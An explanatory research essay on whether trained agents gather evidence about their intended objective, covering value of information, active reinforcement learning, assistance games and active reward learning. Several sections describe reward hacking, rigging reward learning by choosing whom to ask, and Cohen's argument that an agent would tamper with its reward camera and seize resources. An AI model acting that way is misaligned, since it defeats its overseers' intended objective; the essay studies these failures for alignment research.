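# Do trained agents seek evidence about which reward is intended?

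## Uncertainty about the goal and uncertainty about the world

Reinforcement learning trains a computer program, called an agent, to make a series of decisions. The agent observes its surroundings, acts, and receives a number called the reward. Over many repetitions, a training algorithm adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. An agent may do badly because it doesn't know how the world responds to its actions, or because it doesn't know what its designers or users want from it. Exploration of an unfamiliar world is a standard subject in the field. It is much less settled whether trained agents, including those built on language models, also act to find out what their goal is. This would mean asking, watching or running a test when the goal is unclear, giving up some reward if necessary, and then using the answer.

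An agent's policy is the rule that turns its observations into its next action. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training changes the network's weights. An episode is one run of a task from start to finish. The return is the sum of the rewards in an episode, and designers usually discount it so that later rewards count for less. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with a final reward of 1 and a discount factor of 0.99: the reward is worth 0.86 to an agent that reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 to one that takes 17. A two-step detour therefore lowers the return even when there is no explicit penalty for extra steps, and finding something out nearly always takes a detour.

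### Three senses of "reward"

Suppose a household robot must set the table for its owner, who has guests tonight and wants the plates she likes best. Setting the table with those plates is the intended objective, which is what the designer or user wants the agent to achieve. The engineers could not write her taste into a program, so in training a program counted the plates on the table after ten minutes. This count is the implemented reward, the score that training or evaluation actually computes. The grader is whatever computes that score, whether a program, a model or a person. Every plate in the training kitchens was white, and the robot now carries anything white to the table, including napkins and milk cartons. Bringing white things to the table is its learned goal, the goal that best describes what its behaviour pursues, regardless of what earned it reward.

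Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, make the same distinctions under other names, calling them the ideal objective ("wishes"), the design objective ("blueprint") and the revealed objective ("behaviour"). *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) had made a similar distinction, but only for learned systems that search for ways to meet an objective they represent internally. Shah and colleagues do not require an internal representation. They define a goal as anything the agent's behaviour is consistent with in a given setting, so several goals can fit the same agent at once.

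*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) describes an agent in a boat-racing game that found it could score highly by circling in a small lagoon and hitting the same targets repeatedly, while it lost every race. The agent easily found the implemented reward but did not achieve the intended objective of winning races. An agent that is "unsure of its goal" may be unsure of the intended objective or of the implemented reward, and evidence that settles one can leave the other unresolved.

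### Two unknowns in one task

Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, study meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent across many tasks so that it learns to identify and solve a new one quickly. They define a task as a pair of parameters, (c_d, c_r), where c_d fixes the environment dynamics, meaning how the world responds to actions, and c_r fixes the reward function. In their toy problem, the agent moves about a grid of n × n coloured cells and should find the cell with the highest reward and stay there. The experimenters can shuffle which cells are neighbours, which gives (n²)! different worlds, and can separately draw a new reward for every cell. An agent that knows the layout but not the rewards can reach any cell but doesn't know which one to go to, while an agent that knows the rewards but not the layout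 knows which cell is best but not how to reach it.

For the household robot, c_d includes where the plates are and how firm a grip they can withstand, while c_r covers which plates the owner wants out. The robot learns about the world by opening a cupboard to find the plates, and about the goal by holding up a blue plate and waiting for the owner to nod or shake her head. Even if it knew what was on every shelf in the kitchen, it would still need her answer to know which plates she wants. Holding up the plate is an example of objective-directed information gathering, which means taking an action that uses time or other resources to find out which objective applies, and then using the answer.

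A single observation can sometimes reduce uncertainty about both the goal and the world. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that shoes lined up at the entrance of a house are evidence of what the people there want, since somebody took the trouble to line them up. By the same reasoning, a cupboard with blue plates in front and dusty white ones behind shows where the plates are and is also evidence of the owner's taste.

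### Why standard reinforcement learning blurs them

The usual mathematics does not mark the boundary. *A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows the standard textbook in writing one step of the environment as a single distribution, p(s′, r | s, a): the probability that action a in state s leads to next state s′ and reward r. The rules of probability always allow a split,

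p(s′, r | s, a) = p(s′ | s, a) · p(r | s, a, s′),

with the dynamics in the first factor and the reward in the second. But an agent trained to maximise return has no need to keep the factors apart. As Murphy notes, the field typically assumes that both are unknown, and the agent explores to make up for both at once. The simplest exploration rule takes a random action in some small fraction of steps, and it does so regardless of which factor is the uncertain one.

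*A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence* treats the reward as part of the perception that the environment sends to the agent, and the agent's goal as in a sense fixed, since the goal is always to get as much reward as possible. On this view, a standard agent is never unsure of its goal, only of what causes reward, which is a fact about the world. The view is consistent, and much of the disagreement in this area is about whether to accept it. If "the goal" instead means what the owner wants, the reward signal is evidence about the goal, and an agent can know exactly how to obtain the signal while remaining unsure of its goal.

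It also matters where the reward comes from and whether the policy receives it as an input. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (2022) separates "subjective goals", where the agent could compute the reward from its own observations (as when a robot counts plates with its camera), from "objective goals", where an outside observer supplies it (as when a robot's owner presses a button). In many training set-ups, the reward goes only to the algorithm that updates the weights and not to the policy, so the agent cannot observe it whatever it does within an episode. The agents that Grigsby and colleagues study do receive past rewards as part of their history, so they can try something, see the score and adjust their behaviour. But Murphy observes that policies with a memory typically do not plan to gather information, because they do not explicitly represent uncertainty, though meta-learning can produce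 such planning.

### What a visible reward is evidence of

An agent observes the implemented reward, and Everitt and colleagues proved that this can reveal very little about the intended one. They give each state s a true reward R(s) between 0 and 1, and a corruption function C that converts it, state by state, into the reward the agent observes. In a second world, the true reward is 1 − R(s), and the corruption function first undoes this reversal and then applies C. Whatever the agent does, it observes the same things in both worlds. But the true rewards of the two worlds add up to 1 at each step, so any gain in one is an equal loss in the other. Every policy therefore has a worst-case regret (its shortfall against an agent that knows which world it is in) at least half that of the worst possible policy.

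Their example is a house robot that discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives the maximum reading. The robot might distrust the shower reward and bake cakes instead. But it has no more reason to trust the cake reward, which could be the corrupt one. *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward* (Cohen, Hutter and Osborne, 2022) reaches a related conclusion about an idealised agent that learns its goal from observations. When people send a large reward because something in the world pleased them, the agent may conclude that they were pleased by sending the reward, and no observation can refute this.

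These results are less bleak than they sound, because the theorem allows every conceivable corruption, and Everitt and colleagues call it unsurprising for that reason. Real designers make particular kinds of mistakes, so an agent that assumes something about how they chose the reward can use it as evidence about what they wanted. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), a robot is given a written reward function, the decision problem its designer had in mind and a set of possible true rewards, and it infers which true rewards would explain the designer's choice. If the engineers wrote "count the plates" with ordinary kitchens in mind, the robot has reason to doubt that the count reflects what they want when it meets antique plates hanging on a wall. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) separates the goal from the world in its model by assuming that, given the true reward, the designer's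 proxy is statistically independent of the environment. The proxy is then evidence about what the designer wants, but it provides no information about how the world works beyond what the true reward would provide. A visible reward is direct evidence only about the implemented reward, and inferring the intended objective from it requires some assumption about the designer.

### Where evidence about the objective comes from

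The most direct way for an agent to get evidence about its objective is to ask. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (2020) describes a small gridworld in which an agent does not know whether it should collect money or fetch a stethoscope. Collecting money earns 10 if that is the correct objective, and fetching the stethoscope earns 1 if that is. Before asking, the agent gives each objective a probability of one half. It asks by walking onto the square of its father or its mother, and it loses 0.1 reward each turn. Walking there is a query, an action taken to get evidence about the objective. The example also suggests a possible difficulty with queries. If the parents would give different answers, the agent's choice of whom to ask determines which answer it gets, so it has a reason to ask the parent whose answer would let it earn 10 instead of 1.

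An agent can also watch a person who knows the goal. In an assistance game, which *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) formalised, a person and a robot share one reward that depends on parameters only the person knows. The robot gains from learning them even without a separate bonus for curiosity. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets such a game in a kitchen, where the person cannot explain which meal she wants and the robot can respond to her moves before it is certain of the recipe. The information in a move depends on what else she might have done. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) states formally that the change in the robot's belief (the probabilities it assigns to the candidate objectives) depends on the person's entire policy as well as on the action the robot saw.

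Jeon and colleagues use one formula to model answers, demonstrations, corrections and even switching a robot off. They treat each as a choice c from a set of options, where the person picks an option with probability proportional to exp(β · r(c)). The term r(c) is the reward of the robot behaviour that the option stands for, and β measures how reliably the person chooses well. For example, a robot might start out treating "blue plates" and "white plates" as equally likely objectives, with a reward of 1 for the right colour and 0 for the wrong one. If β is 2 and the owner points to blue, the probability of "blue plates" rises from 0.5 to e²/(e² + 1), or about 0.88. If β is 0, her pointing is random and the probability stays at 0.5.

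Trying something and seeing the reward is the source of evidence closest to ordinary reinforcement learning. It provides evidence about the implemented reward, with the limits just described. The same is true of inspecting how one is scored, which a language model agent can sometimes do by reading the test files or the grader's code. This can reveal the implemented reward completely. The agent can then treat the code as evidence of what the user wants, in the spirit of *Inverse Reward Design*, or it can let what the grader rewards guide its behaviour, which is reward-seeking.

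A single piece of evidence is usually not enough to identify the intended reward. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, use the term "feasible set" for the rewards that remain compatible with the feedback. More feedback can shrink this set, but most existing methods pick an arbitrary reward from it and treat it as the true one. An agent that gathered information about its objective would instead look for evidence that distinguishes the rewards in the set.

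### Four tests

Asking a question is poor evidence that an agent was unsure of its goal. The agent may have learned a habit of asking, or it may have been seeking other information. Four tests help distinguish these cases: the agent must give up something to take the action, take it more often when the objective is unclear, use it to learn about the objective rather than the world, and behave differently as a result.

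If an agent can observe its reward without lowering its return, it may do so at random or from habit, so observing doesn't show that it has a use for the information. In *Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020), the agent sees the reward for a step only if it gives up a fixed amount of reward, c. At that step, observing always leaves it worse off by c than taking the same action without observing. An agent that still observes is either wasting reward or can use what it learns later, and observing is worthwhile only if the value of information exceeds c.

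Comparing an agent's behavior with a case where the objective is clear can reveal whether it asks questions out of habit. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues in which the computer asks the user for two unknown values and then evaluates an expression. The model then asked sensible questions about expressions with one or three unknowns, but when the expression was 6 + 2, it asked "What's 6?" This experiment tested questions about missing values, not objectives, but the same comparison is useful for both. Counting questions would have made the model look inquisitive, whereas testing it on an expression with no unknowns showed that it had learned to ask at least once before answering.

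It is often hard to tell whether an agent's action addresses uncertainty about the goal or about the world. A coding agent that asks which file holds the settings is asking about the world, while one that asks whether the old settings should keep working is asking about the goal. Experimenters can design tasks that separate the two. In the set-up of Krueger and colleagues, the agent observes the dynamics freely and incurs a penalty only when it chooses to see a reward, so a penalized observation cannot be about the dynamics. They add that the best agent will sometimes study the dynamics first to decide which rewards to observe, so early exploration of the world can help the agent learn about the goal later. Experimenters can also make the dynamics known and vary only the reward.

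The answer must also affect what the agent does. If the owner shakes her head and the robot sets out the blue plate anyway, the robot wasn't really asking when it held the plate up. The cleanest test is to reverse the answer and see whether the behaviour reverses too. Access to the evidence is not enough, since Shah and colleagues describe an agent that received its own negative rewards as an observation and kept collecting them.

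An agent can pass all four tests and still be pursuing the score. A robot that looks at its owner's face before choosing a plate and a robot that looks at the plate counter may both give something up to look, look more often when they are unsure, and act on what they find. Telling them apart requires a distinguishing situation, one in which the two candidate objectives lead to different behaviour. Suppose the guests are bringing a buffet and the owner wants the table bare, but the counter still goes up with each plate. The robot that consults the owner leaves the table bare, while the one that consults the counter sets out plates.

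## When it pays an agent to find out its reward

An agent that maximises expected reward has reason to consult its owner, or the plate counter, only when it expects to gain more reward from the answer than it loses by getting it. In decision theory, the expected gain from choosing after an observation instead of before it is called the value of information.

### What an answer is worth

Suppose an agent must choose between two actions. Action A pays 10 under objective 1 and nothing under objective 2, and action B pays the reverse. Let p be the agent's belief in objective 1. If it chooses straight away, it expects 10p from A and 10(1 − p) from B, and it takes the larger. If it gets a perfect answer first, it always picks the right action and earns 10. The answer is therefore worth

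10 − max(10p, 10(1 − p)) = 10 · min(p, 1 − p).

The expected gain from asking is 3 for an agent with a belief of 0.7, 1 for an agent with a belief of 0.9, and 0.01 for an agent with a belief of 0.999. If asking reduces the reward by 0.1, only the first two agents should ask.

An imperfect answer is worth less than a perfect one, and any answer is worth nothing if no possible reply would change the agent's choice. If the owner's replies are right 80% of the time, one reply is worth 1 to an agent with a belief of 0.7. It is worth nothing to an agent with a belief of 0.9, because a reply in favour of objective 2 only lowers that belief to about 0.69, and the agent would still choose A.

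All these figures are calculated from the agent's own belief, which may be wrong. Suppose objective 2 is the true one and training has left the agent 99.9% sure of objective 1. The agent estimates that it loses 0.01 points by not asking, but it actually loses 10. If it will face the same choice 1,000 times and can use one answer for all of them, it values that answer at 10 points even when it is 99.9% sure. But if training has made the agent completely certain, it values the answer at zero however many choices follow, so it has no reason to ask. A policy that stores no probabilities and behaves as if only one objective were possible has no reason to ask either.

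Ordinary methods of learning rewards can produce this kind of certainty. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, imagine an assistant that books a flight for Alice. The flights cost $1, $2, $6 and $9 and last 9, 5, 2 and 1 hours. Alice says she wants the shortest flight, but in the past she has usually preferred cheaper ones. An assistant that relies on only one of these sources books the 1-hour or the 9-hour flight without asking, although someone who minds a dollar as much as an hour would want the 5-hour one. Krasheninnikov and colleagues would have the assistant spread its belief over all the trade-offs in between, which gives it a reason to check with Alice. They acknowledge a tension. If both sources favour using soap on the dishes, a household robot shouldn't have to ask about soap, but then it also won't ask when both sources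 are wrong.

More data of the same kind doesn't necessarily help. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) describe an assistant that sees Alice choose vegetables over ice cream. She may enjoy vegetables, or she may dislike them and eat them for her health. A common way to learn a reward function from people's choices assumes that they compare only immediate rewards. Marklund and colleagues proved that if people also consider what each option leads to, this method can return the long-run value of a state in place of its reward, even with unlimited data. In their three-state example, the resulting agent stays forever in an intermediate state, where the true reward is −1 per step, instead of moving on to the goal. The method returns a single reward function, so an agent that takes it at face value has no uncertainty about the reward left to resolve.

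### Paying to see the reward

Krueger and colleagues first presented active reinforcement learning, in which the agent sees its reward only if it pays c, at a workshop in 2016. They had in mind cases such as clinical trials, where the reward is a patient's outcome and measuring it takes an expensive test. Their simplest version is a bandit problem: in each of n rounds the agent chooses one of K options, called arms, whose average rewards it doesn't know. They measure its expected regret,

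Regret_n = E[ Σ_{t=1}^{n} (μ* − R_t + c·Q_t) ],

where μ* is the average reward of the best arm and R_t is the reward the agent earns in round t, seen or unseen. Q_t is 1 if the agent pays to look in that round and 0 if it doesn't. An agent can lose by choosing a poor arm or by paying for looks it didn't need.

Two standard exploration rules don't help an agent decide when to look. Under optimism, the agent assumes each arm is as good as the evidence allows and picks the best. Under Thompson sampling, it draws one set of rewards at random from its belief and acts as if that set were true. Both rules lead the agent to explore because an unfamiliar arm might be the best. But looking subtracts c from the agent's return under every possible set of rewards, including the optimistic and sampled ones, so an agent following either rule never looks.

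The agent could instead estimate what a single look is worth and compare that with c. This greedy estimate makes it stop too early, since one more look rarely changes which arm seems best. For example, with the owner whose replies are right 80% of the time, one reply is worth nothing when the agent's belief in objective 1 is 0.9. But two independent replies in favour of objective 2 would lower that belief to 0.36 and make the agent switch to B, so a pair of replies is worth 0.28. An agent that evaluates questions one at a time would never ask the first. Krueger and colleagues therefore propose a rule that estimates how many looks in a row it would take to change the agent's choice, and compares their total cost with the regret the agent expects if it commits now. In simulated bandits of 10,000 rounds, the rule never quite beat the other methods, but it was more robust to different costs.

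When each look at the reward carries a fixed penalty c, regret also grows faster with the number of rounds n. Telling apart two arms whose averages differ by Δ takes about 1/Δ² observations. In an ordinary bandit, each try of the worse arm loses only Δ, so the agent loses about 1/Δ by finding out which arm is better, and up to nΔ if it never finds out. The worst gap is where these losses are equal, at Δ = n^(−1/2), and regret then grows as n^(1/2). In the active version, the agent loses c per look however small the gap is, so it loses about c/Δ² by finding out. This equals nΔ when Δ = (c/n)^(1/3), and regret grows as n^(2/3). Over a million rounds, ignoring constants, regret is 10,000 instead of 1,000.

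The best strategy in this bandit is to look for a number of rounds and then stop for good, because after a round without looking, the agent knows no more and has less time left to use an answer. An experimenter who watches only the late rounds would therefore see no information gathering, even from an ideal agent.

In tasks with many states, the agent can use the environment dynamics, which it learns free of charge, to decide which rewards to pay for. Every game of chess starts from the same position, for example, so the reward for being there can't affect any decision. Krueger and colleagues estimate the value of knowing one reward as

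VOI = E[ V(π_inf) − V(π_ign) ],

the difference in expected return between an agent that knows this reward and one that doesn't, averaged over the worlds the agent considers possible. Their program looks more often where this value is high, where many episodes remain and where c is low.

They compared the value-of-information programs with simpler rules that look at every state and action up to a fixed number of times. They either tuned that number by hand or chose it by simulating the agent's future. Each run lasted 4,096 episodes, with a penalty of 1 or 10 per look. The value-of-information programs did best in the "long-Y", a path of length 10 on which the agent cannot avoid most states, because they looked only at the last two states, the only ones worth a look. In a chain of length 10 with a reward only at the end, they earned more reward than the simulation-based rule but looked so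 often that they did worse overall once the penalties were subtracted. Results were similar in a 4 × 4 grid with rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1 along the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. When the penalty was high, never looking did remarkably well in the chain, probably because the task was hard and the agent's prior was optimistic.

Krueger and colleagues warn against treating these tests as a rigorous evaluation. The tests also gave the agents the dynamics in advance, so none of them had to learn how the world worked before deciding what to look at. The tests do show that a program built to estimate the value of its looks can direct them to the rewards that matter. Monitored decision processes, a later formalism, allow more varied conditions on when the agent sees its reward.

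### A reward that only the person knows

In active reinforcement learning the agent buys a look at the implemented reward. An assistance game instead makes the intended objective the quantity that the robot is trying to maximise. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* defines the game as

M = ⟨S, {A^H, A^R}, T, {Θ, R}, P₀, γ⟩.

S is the set of states of the world, A^H and A^R are the sets of actions available to the human and the robot, and T gives the probability of each next state after a pair of actions. Θ is the set of possible reward parameters, R(s, a^H, a^R; θ) is the reward that both players receive, and γ is the discount factor. P₀ is a distribution over starting states and values of θ, and the game begins with a draw from it. Both players know P₀, but only the human sees which θ was drawn. The robot's policy takes past states and actions as input, but not past rewards, so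 the robot must learn about θ from what the human does.

The robot has an incentive to learn because it must choose actions by their average reward over its belief about θ, just as the agent with actions A and B had to average over two objectives. The same paper proves that there is an optimal pair of policies that depends only on the current state and the robot's belief. Finding this pair reduces to a single-agent planning problem with |S| · |Θ| hidden states. If the robot can ask questions, it values a question by its effect on later reward and compares it with its other actions.

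An example from the paper can be used to calculate how much evidence about the reward is worth. A person and a robot make office supplies, where each paperclip is worth θ and each staple is worth 1 − θ. The person first makes two items, and then the robot can make either 50 of each or 90 of one kind. If every θ from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the robot's best choice without evidence is 50 of each. This gives a reward of 50, while 90 of one kind gives 45 on average. If the robot could ask for the exact θ, its expected reward would be about 67.8, so it should be willing to give up as much as 17.8 to ask.

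A robot can get most of the benefit of asking by watching the person instead. Suppose the person makes two staples and the robot takes this to mean that θ is below one half. Then 90 staples are worth 67.5 on average, and asking for the exact value of θ would add less than 0.3 to that. The robot has already learned nearly everything it needs, so not asking doesn't mean it is indifferent to the objective.

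The person also gains by teaching the robot. If θ is 0.49 and she chooses as if she were acting alone, she makes two staples, and the robot then makes 90 more, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02 on her own two items, but a robot that infers she values both about equally makes 50 of each, worth 50 to her.

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (2019) contrasts this indirect incentive with rewarding the robot directly for guessing the reward accurately. A robot in an assistance game gains only from answers that improve what it does, whereas a robot rewarded for accuracy would also gain from asking about wall paint when it is supposed to be baking a cake. Krasheninnikov and colleagues use the wall paint example to argue that questions should be relevant and timely.

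The robot's belief depends on the person's whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* notes, so a robot that assumes the wrong policy can misread a good answer. *Literal or Pedagogic Human?* proves that a robot that takes a teaching human's behaviour literally does better than a robot that looks for lessons in the behaviour of a human who isn't teaching. The game assumes that P₀ includes the true θ. It describes the best possible pair of policies but doesn't show that training will find them. Researchers have, however, trained agents in games of this kind, including some in *Learning to Interactively Learn and Assist* (2019) that had no direct access to the reward function.

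### Choosing the parent with the better answer

The value-of-information formula assumes that an answer reveals the objective, but in the two-parent gridworld of *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, the answer sets it. The answer "banker" makes the money worth 10, and "doctor" makes the stethoscope worth 1. Each turn subtracts 0.1 from the reward under either objective. The agent starts one square from its father and two from its mother. The first parent it reaches fixes its objective, and until then it gives each objective a weight of one half.

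The paper compares this standard agent with a "counterfactual" one, whose objective is whatever the mother would say if the agent walked straight to her. The paper treats the mother's answer as correct and trains both agents in four versions of the world, using Q-learning, a basic reinforcement learning algorithm.

| What the parents would say | What the standard agent does | Return by its own count | Return by the mother's answer | Return of the counterfactual agent |
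|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mother "banker", father "doctor" | Visits the mother, then takes the money | 9.5 | 9.5 | 9.9 |
| Both "doctor" | Takes the money without asking | 4.9 | −0.1 | 0.9 |
| All four combinations equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 2.45 | 5.0 |
| Both the same, either equally likely | Asks the father and does as he says | 5.2 | 5.2 | 5.2 |

In the first world, the agent gives up some reward to ask a question whose answer is already certain, then acts on the reply. It learns nothing from the visit, which only makes "banker" its official objective. In the second world, the agent avoids asking. If it asked the father, it would have to fetch the stethoscope, for a return of 0.7, but if it stays officially undecided, it can count half the value of the money. A free answer can't hurt an agent that is really learning, so avoiding one that takes even a little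 reward to get suggests that the answer changes what the agent is scored on. In the third world, the agent asks the father because he is nearer, though only the mother's answer counts.

The paper calls a learning process riggable if the agent's policy can shift the reward function it should expect to learn. Ordinary learning isn't riggable, because an agent's belief after asking a question, averaged over the possible answers, equals its belief before asking. In the first world, however, the agent can move its belief in "banker" from 0.5 to 1 by visiting the mother, or to 0 by visiting the father. The paper proves that in any riggable process, some relabelling of the reward functions would lead the agent to accept a loss under all of them. If visiting the mother added a penalty of 1 under both objectives, an agent facing the disagreeing parents would still visit her, since it would get 10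 − 1 = 9, compared with the 1 it could earn as a doctor.

Even passing this averaging test isn't enough. Suppose an agent is rewarded for winning at chess, a coin toss decides whether it plays white or black, and it can choose before the toss to swap its reward for its opponent's. The chance of being rewarded for a white win is one half either way, but the agent will swap because losing on purpose is much easier than winning. The stronger condition is that the process is uninfluenceable, meaning that the reward function depends only on facts about the environment that the agent can discover but not change.

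The paper's remedy is to define the reward counterfactually. The instruction "Maximise the reward that someone will write in this envelope in an hour" gives the agent a reason to write the reward itself. Changing it to "Maximise the reward that someone would have written if we had never switched you on" removes that reason, because nothing the agent writes is evidence about that reward. The change makes asking worthwhile again in the third world and removes the pointless question in the first. But the designers must define in advance what counts as asking and who counts as a parent, and the paper concedes that a process which people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable.

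An assistance game avoids the problem by fixing θ before the robot acts, so the robot can't change it, though it may misjudge it. With more than one person, it is less clear what the robot should learn. In *Multi-Principal Assistance Games*, Fickinger, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) have the robot maximise the sum of several people's payoffs, which gives each person a reason to exaggerate their preferences. They study how far people are deterred from misleading the robot when they must give something up to show their preferences. *On Agent Incentives to Manipulate Human Feedback in Multi-Agent Reward Learning Scenarios* considers several assistants at once and finds that they may have incentives to manipulate one another's reward functions.

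### The signal and what it stands for

Even with a single source and a fixed objective, an agent may be unsure what its reward refers to. In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, Cohen explains his and his colleagues' argument with an imaginary box that displays how good the world is, as a number from 0 to 1. A camera reads the display and sends the number to the agent as its reward. The agent's past rewards fit both what Cohen calls the distal model, in which the reward equals the number on the box, and the proximal model, in which it equals the number the camera sees. The agent could test which model is right by putting a piece of paper with a different number in front of the camera. The reward would match the number on the paper, and from then on the agent would do best by controlling what the camera sees.

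Cohen's follow-up essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, sets out six assumptions behind the argument. In slightly simplified form they are:

1. A sufficiently advanced agent forms hypotheses about an unknown environment at least as well as a person does.
2. It probably understands the costs and benefits of learning and acts rationally on them.
3. It probably has no large built-in bias against the proximal model.
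4. Testing the two models against each other costs little, according to both.
5. If no theoretical argument could rule out an achievement, an agent with a rich enough choice of actions can probably manage it.
6. A sufficiently advanced agent can probably beat a weaker player in any game it is possible to win.

The first four assumptions amount to a value-of-information argument. The agent considers both models, isn't already certain of the distal one, and would gain more from the answer than it would lose by testing. The last two extend this argument to Cohen's much stronger conclusion that such an agent would take control of its reward and of any resources that could protect it. Someone can accept the value-of-information argument and still doubt the assumptions that lead to this conclusion.

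Cohen describes several cases in which the assumptions fail. An agent that has only seen chessboards will find "reward comes from winning" far simpler than a theory about a computer on Earth that simulates chess, so the third assumption fails and the agent has no reason to test. An agent that cares only about its next few rewards may not think an experiment is worth sacrificing even a little reward. Cohen has also designed a pessimistic agent that violates the second assumption. In his essay, he acknowledges that the original argument left out the condition that a test must be possible. If an agent knows it will never see another reward, no experiment can distinguish the two models, and its best plan is to satisfy both by holding a high number up to the camera and improving the world.

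Designers might try to block the conclusion by telling the agent that rewards from the paper don't count. Cohen replies that if they do so by pressing a button, a new proximal model fits the evidence, in which the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. He thinks it possible that enough such complications would make the proximal model too unwieldy for an agent to consider.

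The paper test, however, shows only what determines the implemented reward. To learn what the designers wanted, the agent would have to infer why they installed the camera, as a robot using *Inverse Reward Design* would. Cohen counts that method among the approaches that might work, but he writes that the agent needs to know which reward schemes the designers could have chosen, and that he has struggled to specify this even in theory.

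The best-known objection is that trained agents may not be trying to get reward. Alex Turner argues in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reward shapes an agent's network during training, and that deep reinforcement learning agents will not come to value the reward signal primarily and for its own sake. An agent rewarded for picking up rubbish learns to recognise and seek rubbish. It need not have any theory of where its reward comes from, so it may have no theory to test.

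Cohen answers with the example of an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, 50 times each. To do well, it must use the early rounds to find out what raises the score and the later rounds to do it, and he sees no real difference between this and trying to get reward. His example is convincing for agents that see their reward while they act and have to work out new goals from it. It is much less convincing for an agent whose reward only adjusts its weights during training on one fixed task, which is the case that best fits Turner's account. Cohen concedes part of this in the interview. He considers an agent that always found a star at the right-hand edge of the screen and then meets one on the left. He says it should try going to either the star or the right-hand edge and see how the reward changes, but it can't do this if it no longer sees rewards after training. Some recent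 language models do inspect their graders, but whether an agent gathers evidence about its reward depends on what it could see during training and how uncertain it still is about what is rewarded.

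## Algorithms built to ask about the reward

In active reinforcement learning, the agent only decides when to look at its reward. In active reward learning, a program also decides what to ask: it learns a reward function by choosing which feedback to request from a person. Its designers write the asking into the program, usually as a loop:

1. Start with a belief over the candidate reward functions.
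2. For each question the program could ask, predict how the person would answer under each candidate, and score the question by how much the answer would teach.
3. Ask the question with the highest score.
4. Raise the probability of the candidates that made the person's answer likely, and lower the others.
5. Go back to step 2 until the questions run out, then plan for the average of the candidate reward functions, weighted by the belief.

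*Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with a flight-booking assistant. Alice wants cheap flights, but she would pay $5 to avoid a stop and $3 to avoid flying overnight. She first writes a reward function that counts only the price, and the assistant picks a $6 flight with a stop. She adds a penalty for stops, and it picks the $7 nonstop flight she wanted. Alice thinks she has finished, but she forgot to penalize overnight flights, and the assistant later books a cheap one.

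Active Inverse Reward Design would have asked Alice to choose between two reward functions. Both ignore stops, but one gives the highest reward to an $8 daytime flight and the other to a $6 overnight flight. The question helps because neither flight is the best on offer. Alice would choose the first reward function, and the program would learn that she minds flying overnight.

### Scoring a question

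The usual score is the expected information gain. For a question q, an answer a, a true reward function r and a record D of earlier questions and answers, it is

EIG(q) = H[a | q, D] − E_{r ~ P(r | D)} H[a | q, r].

H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits. The first term is the program's uncertainty about the person's answer. The second is the uncertainty that would remain if the reward function were known, which comes from noise in the person's answers.

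Suppose a robot thinks its owner is equally likely to want blue plates or white ones, and her replies are right 80% of the time. It has 1 bit of uncertainty about what she will reply. If it knew her taste, it would still have 0.72 bits because she makes mistakes, so her reply would give it 0.28 bits of information about her taste. If she replied at random, its uncertainty would be 1 bit in both cases, and her reply would give it no information.

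A program that leaves out the second term can get stuck. *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Bajgar, Gould and colleagues, 2025) studies programs that infer a reward function from an expert's demonstrations and choose where each demonstration starts. One of its gridworlds has a "jail" cell that nobody can leave. Every action there is equally good, so the expert acts at random. An earlier method that looks for unpredictable actions requested demonstrations from the jail every time and learned nothing useful. Two rules that subtract this noise found an optimal policy within ten steps in all 16 runs.

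Information gain also differs from the value of information. A single reply that is right 80% of the time has no value to an agent with a belief of 0.9, but it has an information gain of 0.10 bits. A program that maximises information gain therefore asks the first question and can go on to a second, whose answer might change its choice. But the gain stays above zero even when asking would lose more reward than the answer could bring, so the program also needs a budget or a stopping rule. *Risk-Aware Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Brown et al., 2018) proposes such a rule. The robot requests demonstrations where its policy might be badly wrong, and it stops when it has enough to perform the task safely.

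### Counting only what could change the policy

Some uncertainty about the reward doesn't affect which action is best. Bajgar and colleagues give an example with two states. In the first, one action pays either 5 or 7, with equal probability, and the other pays 1, so the first action is always better. In the second, each of two actions pays 3 with probability 0.9 and 2 with probability 0.1. There is an 18% chance that one of these actions is better than the other, and the learner doesn't know which. A rule from 2009 scores states by the uncertainty about the expert's action probabilities. It gives the first state 1.0 and the second 0.86, so a learner using it asks about the first state, where the answer can't change which action is best.

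Bajgar and colleagues compare two ways of choosing the starting state s₀ of the next demonstration τ:

Reward-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; r | s₀, D)

PAC-EIG(s₀) = I(τ; E | s₀, D)

Here I(τ; x) is the expected information gain about x. Reward-EIG counts all information about the reward function r. PAC-EIG counts only information about E, which records how the current policy's choice in each state compares with each alternative action. The choice is "correct" if it is at least as good as the alternative, "approximately correct" if it is worse by less than ε(1 − γ), and "not correct" if it is worse by more, where γ is the discount factor.

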